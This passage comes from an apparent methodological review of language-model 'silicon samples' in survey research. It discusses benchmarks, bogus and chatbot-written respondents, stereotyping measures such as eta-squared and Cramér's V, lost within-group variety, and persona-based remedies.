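A correlation does not depend on the overall level of the ratings. Suppose three products have real averages of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 and simulated averages of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4. The correlation is perfect, though every simulated average is too low by at least 0.8. The models that kept replying 3 also scored about 80 percent on this measure, because their occasional 2s and 4s went to the right products. The written replies fixed most of this problem. GPT-4o rose from 0.26 to 0.88 on a separate measure of how closely the spread of simulated ratings matched the real spread, where 1 is a perfect match.

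The language model also outperformed a simple baseline. Maier and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on half of the surveys, using respondents' demographics and the products' general features, and had it predict the other half. It scored 65 percent, while the language model scored 88 percent without training on any of the surveys. The language model evidently got useful information from the product descriptions themselves.

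Maier and colleagues mention two limits that give reason to expect weaker results on other surveys. They adjusted the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys they used for the test. People also discuss toothpaste and shampoo at length online, so the models had plenty of text to learn from.

The result shows how well the models ranked products, not how accurately they portrayed each group. Personas helped with the ranking, since removing the demographics lowered Gemini's score from 92 to 50 percent. The simulated respondents followed the real patterns for income and, less consistently, for age, but they did not reliably reproduce those for gender, region or ethnicity. Only nine of the surveys had recorded ethnicity. GPT-4o also overreacted to one description of a low income, possibly because the wording was dramatic.

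Simulations have done much worse on other consumer questions. In *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, Morris and Leff found errors averaging 19.8 points on brand awareness, product use and demand. The simulation greatly overstated how many people drink a lot of coffee and inflated the figures for well-known brands. Verasight, the report's publisher, has the opposite commercial interest from Maier and colleagues, but the two results are compatible, because a model that ranks new product ideas well can still be bad at estimating what percentage of people buy something.

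### A statistical copy as the rival

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Plausible but Not Valid*, using a questionnaire about work and organizational change that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed in 2020. Its 68 questions formed scales for traits such as engagement at work, so the answers had to make sense together as well as individually. The researchers gave 37 models, including several leading ones from mid-2026, descriptions of 100 of these employees and had each model complete the whole questionnaire as each person.

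A score from 0 to 1 combined five comparisons between the simulated answers and the real sample: the spread of answers to each question, the correlations between questions, the consistency of the main attitude scale, a chain of effects from attitudes through engagement to performance, and differences between demographic groups.

| Source of the 100 sets of answers | Similarity to the human sample |
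|---|---|
| The best language model | 0.81 |
| A statistical copy, with no language model | 0.82 |
| The real answers of the same 100 people | 0.89 |

The statistical copy was a Gaussian copula, an old technique that uses real answers to generate artificial ones with the same spread on each question and the same correlations between questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė built it from the other 163 employees, so it had no data on the 100 people whose answers it simulated. It did as well as the best of 37 language models, though the comparison favors it somewhat because those 163 employees were also part of the 263-person benchmark. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) also compared models with baselines fitted to human data.

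A high score here is weak evidence about stereotypes, since group differences account for only a tenth of it. In a separate test that is more useful for studying stereotypes, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only one fact in a persona and measured how far the answers moved, in units of the human standard deviation (the typical distance of a person's answer from the average).

| Fact changed | Shift in simulated answers | Difference between real groups |
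|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Changing the gender moved the answers by only 0.06. On these topics, the models did not produce large false gender differences, and their differences by role were about the right size. This is one of the better results for simulated respondents on any measure of stereotyping. However, the sample was small and three quarters women, and most of the comparisons couldn't have detected small group differences. The topic probably helped, because popular culture has few strong stereotypes about how Lithuanian women feel about reorganizations.

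Each simulated employee also used a narrower range of the scale than a real one did, and a simple program could tell the simulated answers from the human ones almost perfectly. The simulated data showed statistically significant chains of cause and effect on four of seven paths where the human data showed none.

### Elections

Forecasting an election tests a model against results that it can't have memorized and that don't depend on a survey. Verasight did this for 14 competitive Senate races in November 2026. It created 1,000 personas for each state, adjusting their mix to match the 2024 results and current party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with preliminary results and with the polling averages from the same day.

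| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight. Its square equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around that lean. Without the lean, the errors would have been about 6 points for the simulation and 5 for the polls. Most of the polls' advantage therefore came from their smaller lean, and 14 races are too few to conclude much from the remaining difference.

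Verasight sells human surveys, so it benefits when simulations do worse than real samples, and it built the simulation that did worse here. However, it set the forecasts in advance and used a strong recent model. It also chose a subject that suits simulation, since party predicts most votes and there is a lot of writing about elections online.

Ballots are secret, so official results can't show how young people or Black voters voted. Verasight used another survey, the CNN Voter Poll, for those comparisons. The simulated respondents usually got the direction of a group difference right, with a correlation of 0.79, but underestimated its size. Their largest errors were for young voters, independents who lean toward neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. The backstories in "Out of One, Many" had the same weakness with people who leaned toward neither party.

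A simulation of the 2026 House elections missed in the other direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, for some, recent news. Compared with demographics alone, these additions moved the estimates toward the Democrats, which was the right direction judging by the polls, but too far. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. If the House polls understated Democrats relative to the actual vote, as the Senate polls did, the simulation's error was smaller than this 10-point gap. Even so, one 2026 simulation leaned Republican and another leaned well toward the Democrats, so there is no standard political bias that a campaign could subtract.

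### When the human sample is at fault

All of these tests assume that the human answers are real, but many answers in opt-in surveys come from what survey researchers call bogus respondents. Some click through at random to collect the payment, and others claim to belong to whatever group the survey seems to be recruiting.

Keeter (2024), in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, describes how opt-in polls can distort findings about a group. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked the question of its own panel, which it recruits by random sampling, the figure was 3 percent. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12 percent of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Opt-in estimates for Hispanic adults were also unreliable.

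If researchers had used the 20 percent figure as the benchmark, they would have seen a large error in a simulation that put Holocaust denial among young people at 3 percent, and would have accepted one that reproduced a false and insulting picture of them.

Bogus responses affect small groups the most. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes 20 transgender respondents and 30 people who click at random. If 10 of the 30 tick "transgender", a third of the respondents recorded as transgender are bogus, although bogus respondents make up only 3 percent of the survey.

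Removing them is difficult. Pew Research Center (2026) compared three ways to do it, including trap questions that a careless person will get wrong. Matching respondents to voter records made the estimates less accurate, perhaps because it also removes real people who aren't registered to vote.

Language models have added another source of false survey answers. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling discusses fraud by bad actors, but a genuine participant can also paste a question into a chatbot and submit the reply. Trap questions do little to catch this, because a chatbot follows instructions more carefully than most people do. When Pew Research Center reviewed written answers for signs of bogus respondents, its categories included "Probable AI", for replies with phrases such as "As an AI" or an overly formal style that a person was very unlikely to use. Two people independently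 coded a random sample of 300 answers to check that the categories worked. This method catches only the obvious cases, since anyone can tell a chatbot to write casually.

Chatbot answers are especially harmful in a test of simulated respondents because they make the benchmark more like the simulation, so the model looks more accurate than it is. Suppose 60 percent of a group supports a policy and a model estimates 90 percent. If a fifth of the supposedly human answers come from chatbots with the same tendency, the benchmark rises to 66 percent (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90), and the model's apparent error falls from 30 points to 24.

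A probability sample protects well against mass fraud because nobody can join without an invitation sent to a randomly chosen address, but it can't stop an invited person from using a chatbot. For written answers and interviews, researchers can record whether a participant pasted in text, or hold some of the interviews live. If they have to use an opt-in sample, they should run the comparison with and without the suspect respondents and report how many they removed from each group. They should also ask the whole sample a few questions with known answers, such as whether they command a submarine, because a group in which one person in ten says yes can't serve as a benchmark.

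## Measuring exaggerated differences between groups and lost variety within them

With a sound human benchmark, a researcher can measure how much a simulation exaggerates differences between groups and how much disagreement it removes within them. Eta-squared is sensitive to both faults, so it can help flag a problem but does not distinguish between them.

### Splitting the variation in answers

The variance of a set of answers is their average squared distance from the mean. When respondents belong to groups, it divides exactly into two parts:

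total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups.

The part between groups depends on how far each group's average lies from the overall average. The part within groups depends on how much people differ from their own group's average. Eta-squared is the first part as a share of the whole:

eta-squared = variance between groups ÷ total variance.

It is 0 when every group has the same average, and 1 when knowing a person's group is enough to know the answer. Chen and colleagues calculate it for both samples and subtract:

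stereotyping index = eta-squared among simulated respondents − eta-squared among real people.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other support a policy. Count support as 1 and opposition as 0. The overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average differs from the overall average by 0.1, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01, and eta-squared is 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 0.04. The remaining variance, 0.24, comes from disagreement within the groups.

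If the simulated groups instead support the policy at 95 and 5 percent, the topline still matches exactly at 50 percent. But each group is now 0.45 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.2025, eta-squared is 0.81, and the index is 0.77. Variance within each group falls by about four fifths, from 0.24 to 0.0475.

A simulation can also make the opposite error and erase the real difference between the groups. If it puts both groups at 50 percent, eta-squared is 0 and the index is −0.04. Simulated members of each group then disagree with each other slightly more than real members do.

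Real groups seldom differ much, so erasing a difference can lower the index only a little, while exaggerating one can raise it a lot. In this example, the index can't fall below −0.04 but could rise to 0.96. If a model exaggerated the gap this badly on one question and erased it on nine others, the average index would still be positive, at about 0.04, and reporting only that average would hide the nine erased gaps.

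### What to report alongside eta-squared

The same index can describe quite different simulations.

| Support in the two groups | Topline | Gap | Variance within groups | Eta-squared | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real: 60% and 40% | 50% | 20 points | 0.24 | 0.04 | |
| Simulated: 95% and 5% | 50% | 90 points | 0.0475 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Simulated: 50% and 50% | 50% | none | 0.25 | 0 | −0.04 |
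| Simulated: 95% and 95% | 95% | none | 0.0475 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Simulated: 40% and 60% | 50% | 20 points, reversed | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 |

A simulation that reverses the difference between groups has a perfect index of 0, because squaring removes the direction of the difference. A simulation in which nearly everybody agrees has an index of −0.04, the same as one that preserves all the disagreement.

On longer scales, the index can be high even when the gap between groups is accurate. In the earlier example, real 70-year-olds average 6 on a ten-point scale and real 30-year-olds average 4. If the standard deviation within each group is 2, eta-squared is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. If every simulated person gives their group's average, eta-squared is 1 and the index is 0.8, although the simulated gap is two points, the same as the real one.

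The index also depends on group size, which matters especially for minorities. If only one group in the original example is wrong, at 95 percent instead of 60, the index is 0.30 when the groups are equal in size. If that group makes up 5 percent of the sample, the index is only 0.05, although its members are misrepresented just as badly. A study of a small group should therefore calculate the index with equal numbers from each group, in both the human and simulated samples.

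Alongside any eta-squared, researchers should report each group's average, the size and direction of the gap between groups, and the standard deviation within each group.

Some answers can't be averaged at all. If a question asks where people get most of their news, the options might be television, podcasts and friends, which have no numeric order. Cramér's V works from a table that counts how many members of each group chose each option. For each cell, the researcher works out the count to expect if all groups answered alike, then adds up (actual count − expected count)² ÷ expected count over the whole table. The sum is called chi-squared, and

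V = √(chi-squared ÷ (n × (m − 1))),

where n is the number of respondents and m is the number of groups or the number of options, whichever is smaller. V runs from 0, for no connection between group and answer, to 1. With two groups and two options it equals the square root of eta-squared, so it is 0.2 for the real people in the example and 0.9 for the groups at 95 and 5 percent. It ignores direction as well.

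### Four models on two large surveys

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as happiness, abortion and trust in banks, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Each persona listed a real respondent's demographics, including political views for the Americans and country for the international sample. In one prompt, they asked for the single answer this person would give, and in another, for the probability of each option.

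No model predicted individuals better than a lookup table that returns the usual answer of real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the best model tied with the table at 58.9 percent correct, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2 percent from the same facts. On the international questions, the table got 38.8 percent right and the best model 27.7 percent. Many of those questions have ten-point scales, which make exact matches difficult, but the models also scored lower than the table when near misses earned partial credit.

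On the American questions, the probability prompt matched the overall survey results much more closely than single answers did. Its mismatch scores ranged from 0.011 to 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions.

The models exaggerated the differences between political groups. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5 percent of the variation among real people and up to about 67 percent in a model. Real Americans mostly don't fit the stereotypes of the left-winger who hates bankers and the right-winger who defends them. Across the survey's seven political categories, from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, the share of real people with "a great deal"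 of confidence in banks ranged only from 13 to 24 percent.

Larger models were no better. With the probability prompt, the median index on the American questions was 0.104 for Sonnet and 0.059 for the smaller Haiku. On the international questions, when the models gave single answers, the median was 0.136 for the larger Llama and 0.030 for the smaller one. A low index doesn't make the small Llama a good choice, because random errors also weaken the link between group and answer. It was the least accurate model on the American questions and failed to return usable probabilities for 85 percent of the international prompts.

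The averages warrant caution, partly because only three of the ten American questions had answers with a numeric order, so the index for that survey covers only happiness, gender roles and banks. Cramér's V, which covered all ten questions, gave a consistent result. When the models gave single answers, its median was 0.15 higher than the human value for Sonnet and 0.11 higher for Haiku.

The other problem, which affects both measures, is that Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from everyone in the surveys but the models' figures from about 100 respondents per question. Small samples inflate eta-squared. If answers are unrelated to group, its expected value is (k − 1) ÷ (n − 1) for k groups and n respondents, which is about 0.06 for seven political categories and 100 respondents. The study resampled the same 100 respondents to get a confidence interval, which does not remove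 this inflation. Chance could therefore account for a good part of a median index between 0.03 and 0.10, but not for the gap between 67 percent and 1.5 percent.

### How exaggeration changes a decision

Chen and colleagues also imagined a team that uses the simulation to choose which group to target. For each question and each way of dividing people into groups, they compared which group had the largest share of people at the top of the answer scale and how large the gap was between the highest and lowest groups.

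- The typical model inflated gaps two- to fourfold. For Sonnet's single answers, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones.
- Sonnet's single answers pointed to the wrong group in 50 percent of the American cases and 72 percent of the international ones.
- In 28 percent of the international cases, Sonnet produced a gap of at least 25 points where real groups differed by 10 or less. For Haiku and the larger Llama, the figure reached 41 percent.

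In one case, simulated people at different levels of education differed by 74 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for making sure that everyone is provided for. Real people differed by less than 5 points.

The difference in sample size matters even more here than for the index. If 100 people divide evenly into seven groups, and half of every group truly agrees with a statement, the highest and lowest groups will differ by about 36 points on average by chance. A survey of 100 real people would also inflate gaps and often pick the wrong group. Chen and colleagues did not compare the models with human samples of that size, so the figures of 50 and 72 percent probably overstate how much worse a simulation is than a small survey. The 74-point split, with a confidence interval of 60 to 86 points, is much too large to be due to chance.

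These errors are a practical danger for a campaign because they all lean in the same direction. A small human sample produces false splits between groups at random, so a second sample usually won't repeat them, but a second simulation will probably repeat the false splits of the first.

### Whether models flatten groups or exaggerate them

Chen and colleagues present their result as the opposite of a common worry that models flatten groups, by which they mean that models understate differences between groups. Most other researchers use "flatten" to mean losing variety within a group, and the evidence for that is strong. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, a 2025 study of the 2020 American National Election Studies, found that models consistently overestimated how common the main opinion was within a subgroup. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites six comparisons in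 which simulated answers varied less than human ones. In *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson report lost variety in free text as well.

Lost variety and exaggerated gaps can occur together, as they did among Pew's digital twins, and favoring the likelier answer could produce both. Suppose a model has learned each group's true percentages but is sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes the likelier answer even more likely. Groups at 60 and 40 percent then come out at 79 and 21, so a gap of 20 points grows to 59. Groups at 80 and 90 percent come out at 99.0 and 99.9, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 1. Every group loses variety, but the gap widens when the groups lean in opposite directions and nearly disappears when both lean strongly the same way. The same model can therefore exaggerate the gap on one question and understate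 it on another.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) give the clearest measurements of both faults together in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They simulated the respondents of three American surveys on political issues, using personas with six facts, including party and ideology. They tested Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B on all three surveys and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on one, for seven tests in all. The table gives each result as a multiple of the value among real people.

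| | Simulated respondents | A second human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4 to 2.2 | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 0.41 to 0.91 | 1.00 to 1.04 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 2.5 to 7.6 | 1.01 to 1.20 |

In every test, the models placed the parties too far apart and made each party's members too alike. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model, did worst on all three measures. It answered each persona's questions together, while the other models answered them separately. This may have made its answers more uniform, but the result gives no reason to expect that better models alone will fix the problem.

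One fault can also shrink while the other gets worse. Bang and colleagues added an instruction telling the model that real people often hold mixed views and that it should answer as a specific individual, not a typical member of a group. In all seven tests, the gap between the parties narrowed but variety within them also fell, so measuring only the gap would have made the instruction look successful.

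The form of the question also matters. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared simulating people one at a time with asking the model directly for a group's distribution of answers. The direct question was generally more accurate, but it reversed the usual error: the models underestimated how alike the members of ideological groups are. This underestimate was largest for liberals and smallest for the very conservative. Restoring disagreement within groups doesn't necessarily correct the differences between them. In Chen and colleagues' test, a probability prompt made toplines more accurate but did not remove the exaggerated link between group and answer.

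The topic may also matter. Chen and colleagues asked only about attitudes and values, many of which people argue about along ideological or national lines. Their test could hardly have detected the differences in daily life, such as access to services, that Ratto found models erase. I suspect that models exaggerate differences when a group is famous for its views on the subject, and erase differences that come from circumstances few people write about. Pew's finding of exaggerated gaps fits this explanation, but *Necessary for What?* reports that models shrink differences in attitudes, which does not fit well, so the explanation remains a guess.

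A simulation whose respondents are too alike may still get the direction of a group difference right. In a preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to new questions, including some about housing and walking. The simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people did. But for three of the four ways the study divided people into groups, their answers correctly showed which questions the groups would answer differently and in which direction. This makes simulation useful for choosing questions for a real survey, but it doesn't justify publishing simulated estimates of how large a group difference is.

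In some models the differences between groups almost disappear. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on Pew surveys, using 169 combinations of identities such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2 percent of the distance between those predictions and the real answers. Yet at some points inside the network, groups with similar real opinions had similar patterns of activity. The distances between groups' patterns and the distances between their opinions had a correlation of up to 0.63. The network contained a fair amount of information about which groups resemble each other, but very little of it affected the answers.

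Predictions taken directly from one of those points were 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey than the model's own answers, but they gave almost no information about which group scored higher on any particular question.

### Combinations of answers that real people give

All the measures so far apply to one question at a time, so a simulation made up entirely of stereotyped people can pass them. Suppose half of a group wants stricter gun laws and half wants lower taxes. Among the real members, a quarter want both, a quarter want neither, a quarter want only stricter gun laws, and a quarter want only lower taxes. A simulation might contain only people who want stricter gun laws but not lower taxes, and people who want lower taxes but not stricter gun laws. Each question still splits evenly, so variance, eta-squared and Cramér's V are all correct. But the simulation leaves out the half of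 the group that fits neither political type, because they want both policies or neither.

In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measure how well a simulated sample represents real people. They treat each respondent as a list of 100 answers and define the distance between two respondents as the average difference per question. For each real person, they find the distance to the most similar simulated one. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, to focus on the real people with the poorest matches, and divide it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbors. A score of 1 means the simulated sample represents people as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

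The test used American respondents from the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. Each comparison involved 100 simulated and 100 real people who shared up to eight demographic facts.

| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
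| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, corrected to match the real percentages | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

A program that picked each answer separately, ignoring which opinions go together, represented real people better than any of the six language models. The comparison favors this program and the copula, a statistical model that accounts for how answers are related, because Kumagae and Kaneko built both from the answers of the people they were trying to match. Correcting the language models' percentages gave those models similar help, and they then beat the program but not the copula.

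Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.3-70B produced mostly typical people, so each simulated person resembled a real one, but many real people had no simulated counterpart. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b tended to produce people whose combinations of answers were unlike anyone's in the human sample. Stronger models from OpenAI and Google scored somewhat better in most cases and produced more typical people. Showing a model all of the simulated person's earlier answers, instead of at most three, improved its results every time, but no model matched the copula.

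Simulating more people is a poor remedy. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested at that scale still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while separate draws reached 1.00.

In a study of stereotypes, the people missing from a simulated sample matter most. Stereotypes leave out people such as a lesbian who opposes gun control and goes to church every week. A silicon sample can have the right percentages of churchgoers and gun-control opponents among lesbians and still include no one who is both.

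### Giving simulated people stable opinions of their own

Bang and colleagues explain the problem using Philip Converse's argument from the 1960s that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that only those who follow politics closely hold consistent views across issues. Simulated respondents all behave like people who follow politics closely. In the seven tests, their answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's answers.

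Researchers often respond by raising the temperature, asking for diversity or adding a backstory. These steps weaken the correlations mostly by making answers more random, so the answers change when the questions are asked again. In one of the surveys, real people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and moved from one side of the scale to the other 8.1 percent of the time. Qwen's simulated respondents switched sides 15 to 18 percent of the time with these steps. A campaign that ran such a simulation before and after an advertisement would see changes that the advertisement didn't cause.

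The alternative is to give each persona lasting quirks. Bang and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Draw extra traits at random for each persona: how closely the person follows politics, how much they care about six basic values, and on which issues they depart from their party. People who follow politics less depart more often. A strong Democrat might turn out to be more conservative than most Democrats on climate policy and more liberal on regulating banks.
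2. Read the model's probability for each answer.
3. Sharpen those probabilities, which is the same calculation as setting the temperature to 0.15, so that the person answers consistently. Low temperature usually removes variety, but here the variety is already in the personas.
4. Shift the answers until the totals match published human results, either for the whole sample or for each party.

On the survey with the ten-day retest, Qwen's correlations between unrelated issues fell to 1.10 times the human level, and its simulated respondents switched sides 7.4 percent of the time. Bang and colleagues then compared methods at equal consistency, so that random answers couldn't give any method an advantage. Their method had the smallest error in the pattern of correlations in all six combinations of survey and open model. On the retest survey with Qwen, its error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for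 the next-best method and 1.10 for a second human sample. Filling the personas with hobbies and daily routines instead did much worse, so longer descriptions alone don't explain the gain.

The repair can overcorrect. When the last step used only overall totals, not party results, the simulated gap between the parties on two of the surveys fell to between 65 and 83 percent of its real size. Gemma's respondents became more stubborn than real people, switching sides only 0.4 percent of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol improved when Bang and colleagues matched overall totals but did worse than with a plain persona when they matched each party's totals, because it applied every quirk too uniformly. Quirks also had no effect on issues that the persona didn't name.

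The personas still reacted too strongly to messages. In an experiment with news stories about topics such as crime and health care, real people's opinions moved by 0.10 standard deviations. The opinions of Qwen's plain personas moved by 0.64, and those of its personas with quirks moved by 0.39.

A more serious limit for studying stereotypes is that the method picks at random which simulated respondents depart from their party's usual positions. The sample then includes a believable number of unconventional Democrats, but the method doesn't show what unconventional Democrats are really like, or whether bisexual ones differ from straight ones. Finding that out requires complete sets of answers from real people.

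Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, use such data to train two models. The first estimates how often people choose each answer, and the second learns from whole questionnaires which answers occur together. The second model then fills in many questionnaires, and a program selects among them so that the percentage giving each answer matches the first model's estimate. The program keeps or drops whole questionnaires, so each simulated person's answers stay together as the second model wrote them.

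When trained on only 1,000 real Europeans, the combined method matched responses to single questions exactly as well as a model trained on one question at a time. The two differed widely on Cronbach's alpha, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistently people answer related questions. The combined method's alpha differed from the human value by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.41 for the model trained on one question at a time.

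## Checking open-ended answers for outsiders' views and caricature

Variance, eta-squared and similar measures require numerical answers. When simulated respondents answer in their own words, a stereotype can appear in the tone, choice of topic or emphasis, and converting the answer into a number removes it.

Suppose two models simulate the 34-year-old lesbian in Ohio who is "fairly satisfied" with the health care near her home. Both choose the right option, and the researcher then asks why. These answers are invented:

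- Answer A: "As a lesbian, I'm grateful to have found an affirming clinic where I can be my authentic self. Everyone deserves care that celebrates who they are."
- Answer B: "The clinic's ten minutes away and the nurse is lovely, but I waited five weeks to get my knee looked at. My wife just drives to Columbus."

A campaign would conclude from answer A that lesbians want clinics to affirm them, and from answer B that the waiting list is too long. Some real lesbians do talk like A, so nobody can tell that A is a stereotype just by reading it. A researcher can compare A with what members of the group and outsiders write, or with what the same model writes when the prompt omits the identity or the topic.

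### Comparing a model with members and with outsiders

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson made the first kind of comparison in *Large language models that replace human participants*. In July and August 2023, they ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna. They covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, including combinations such as Black women. For each identity, they hired 100 people who had it and 100 who didn't, 3,200 in total.

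The researchers used nine questions. One asked what it is like to hold the identity in America today. Two asked for political opinions on subjects where the groups were likely to differ most, such as immigration or gun control. Three asked for a judgment, such as whether a message was offensive. The other three, including one about the possible harms of an imaginary app, tested whether personas widen the range of answers.

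The test for misportrayal has five steps:

1. Members answer as themselves. For example, 100 non-binary people describe what life is like for a non-binary person.
2. Outsiders answer the same question as if they were members.
3. The model answers 100 times, with an instruction to speak from the perspective of a non-binary person living in America.
4. The researchers delete phrases such as "as a woman", so that the label itself can't decide the result.
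5. They measure whether the model's answers are closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

The last step relies mainly on sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a separate program computes from a text. Developers train the program to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so "I waited weeks for an appointment" should be close to "It took a month to see a doctor". The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is

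cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|).

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| is the length of the arrow that represents list a. The similarity is 1 when both arrows point the same way. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

Wang and colleagues measured how far the model's answers were, on average, from all of a group's answers, and how far they were from the nearest one. They repeated this with a cruder measure based on how many words and word pairs two texts share. They also placed each answer on a five-point scale, for example by how hard it makes life sound, and compared the distributions and averages of these scores. With six measures and four models, there were 24 comparisons per question.

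The table counts the comparisons in which the model was closer to outsiders by a statistically significant margin.

| Simulated identity | What life is like (of 24) | Two political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models' answers were also closer to those of outsiders in 27 of 48 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 for women. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see the crowds at the border. The judgment questions showed no such pattern because naming an identity barely changed the answers.

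Wang and colleagues suggest that White people top the list because White Americans rarely remark on being White, so text that mentions it often comes from other people.

These counts measure how consistently the models leaned toward outsiders, not how far. The six measures also reuse the same texts, so the 24 comparisons are much weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments. Members and outsiders often barely differed, and the clearest differences were for identities such as Black people and Black women. For many other identities, "closer to outsiders" may mean only slightly closer.

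Chatbot use among the human participants is another possible source of error. One of the researchers read eight sets of human answers about life with the identity and estimated how many came from a chatbot. For non-binary people, the estimate was 2 of the 100 members and 6 of the 100 outsiders. Six chatbot texts among the outsiders' answers could make a model's answers look like an outsider's, especially on the nearest-answer measure, where one text can be the closest match for many of the model's answers. But chatbot use can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates for women were more lopsided, at 0 members and 8 outsiders, and women were not among the groups that stood out on that question.

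### Lost variety in free text, and two attempted remedies

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models understated the variety within each group. They measured the share of unusual words and word pairs in each answer, two forms of spread among the answers' embeddings, and how many points of the five-point scale 100 answers covered. Nearly every model's answers varied less than those of the human members for nearly every identity and measure. Simulated non-binary people kept describing how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns, while real ones raised complications, such as using both "he" and "they", or other people's ideas about who qualifies as non-binary.

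The five-point measure is the least reliable. People rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers after seeing examples of only scores 1, 3 and 5. That may partly explain why answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover just three of the five points.

To reduce misportrayal, Wang and colleagues proposed replacing the identity label with a name that suggests the identity, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man, because names, unlike labels, often appear beside text that the person wrote. They tried two names for each of four groups. For Black men and Black women, names often moved the simulated answers toward those of group members, though not all the way, with exceptions such as Black men simulated by Llama 2. Names helped less for White men and women.

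A name can't signal that someone is blind or bisexual, so using names to indicate identity won't help many of the groups that need a remedy. A name can also suggest the wrong identity. When Lutz and colleagues used surnames common among Black Americans, the simulated person was sometimes a Frenchman, such as Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a history enthusiast from Paris.

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce flattening by raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, from 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4. At 1.4, the model wrote nonsense. Its share of unusual words reached the human level only at that setting, and the other three measures still fell short.

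Changing the temperature is not much more useful with newer models. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 990 ideas from each source into categories and counted the different combinations. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the model's count from 89 to 97, while people's ideas had 209. One of the newer models in that study, gpt-5.6-sol, doesn't let users change the temperature.

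Mixing many personas has worked better on creative tasks. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026), mixing personas increased the variety of model outputs relative to people's in eight of nine combinations of model and task. For slogans by Claude Sonnet 4.5, variety rose from 0.67 to 0.96, where 1 is the human level. But *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) gave every writer in a human pool a simulated counterpart with the same background, made each design choice in the simulation's favor, and still found that the models could not simulate the collective creativity that comes from human diversity.

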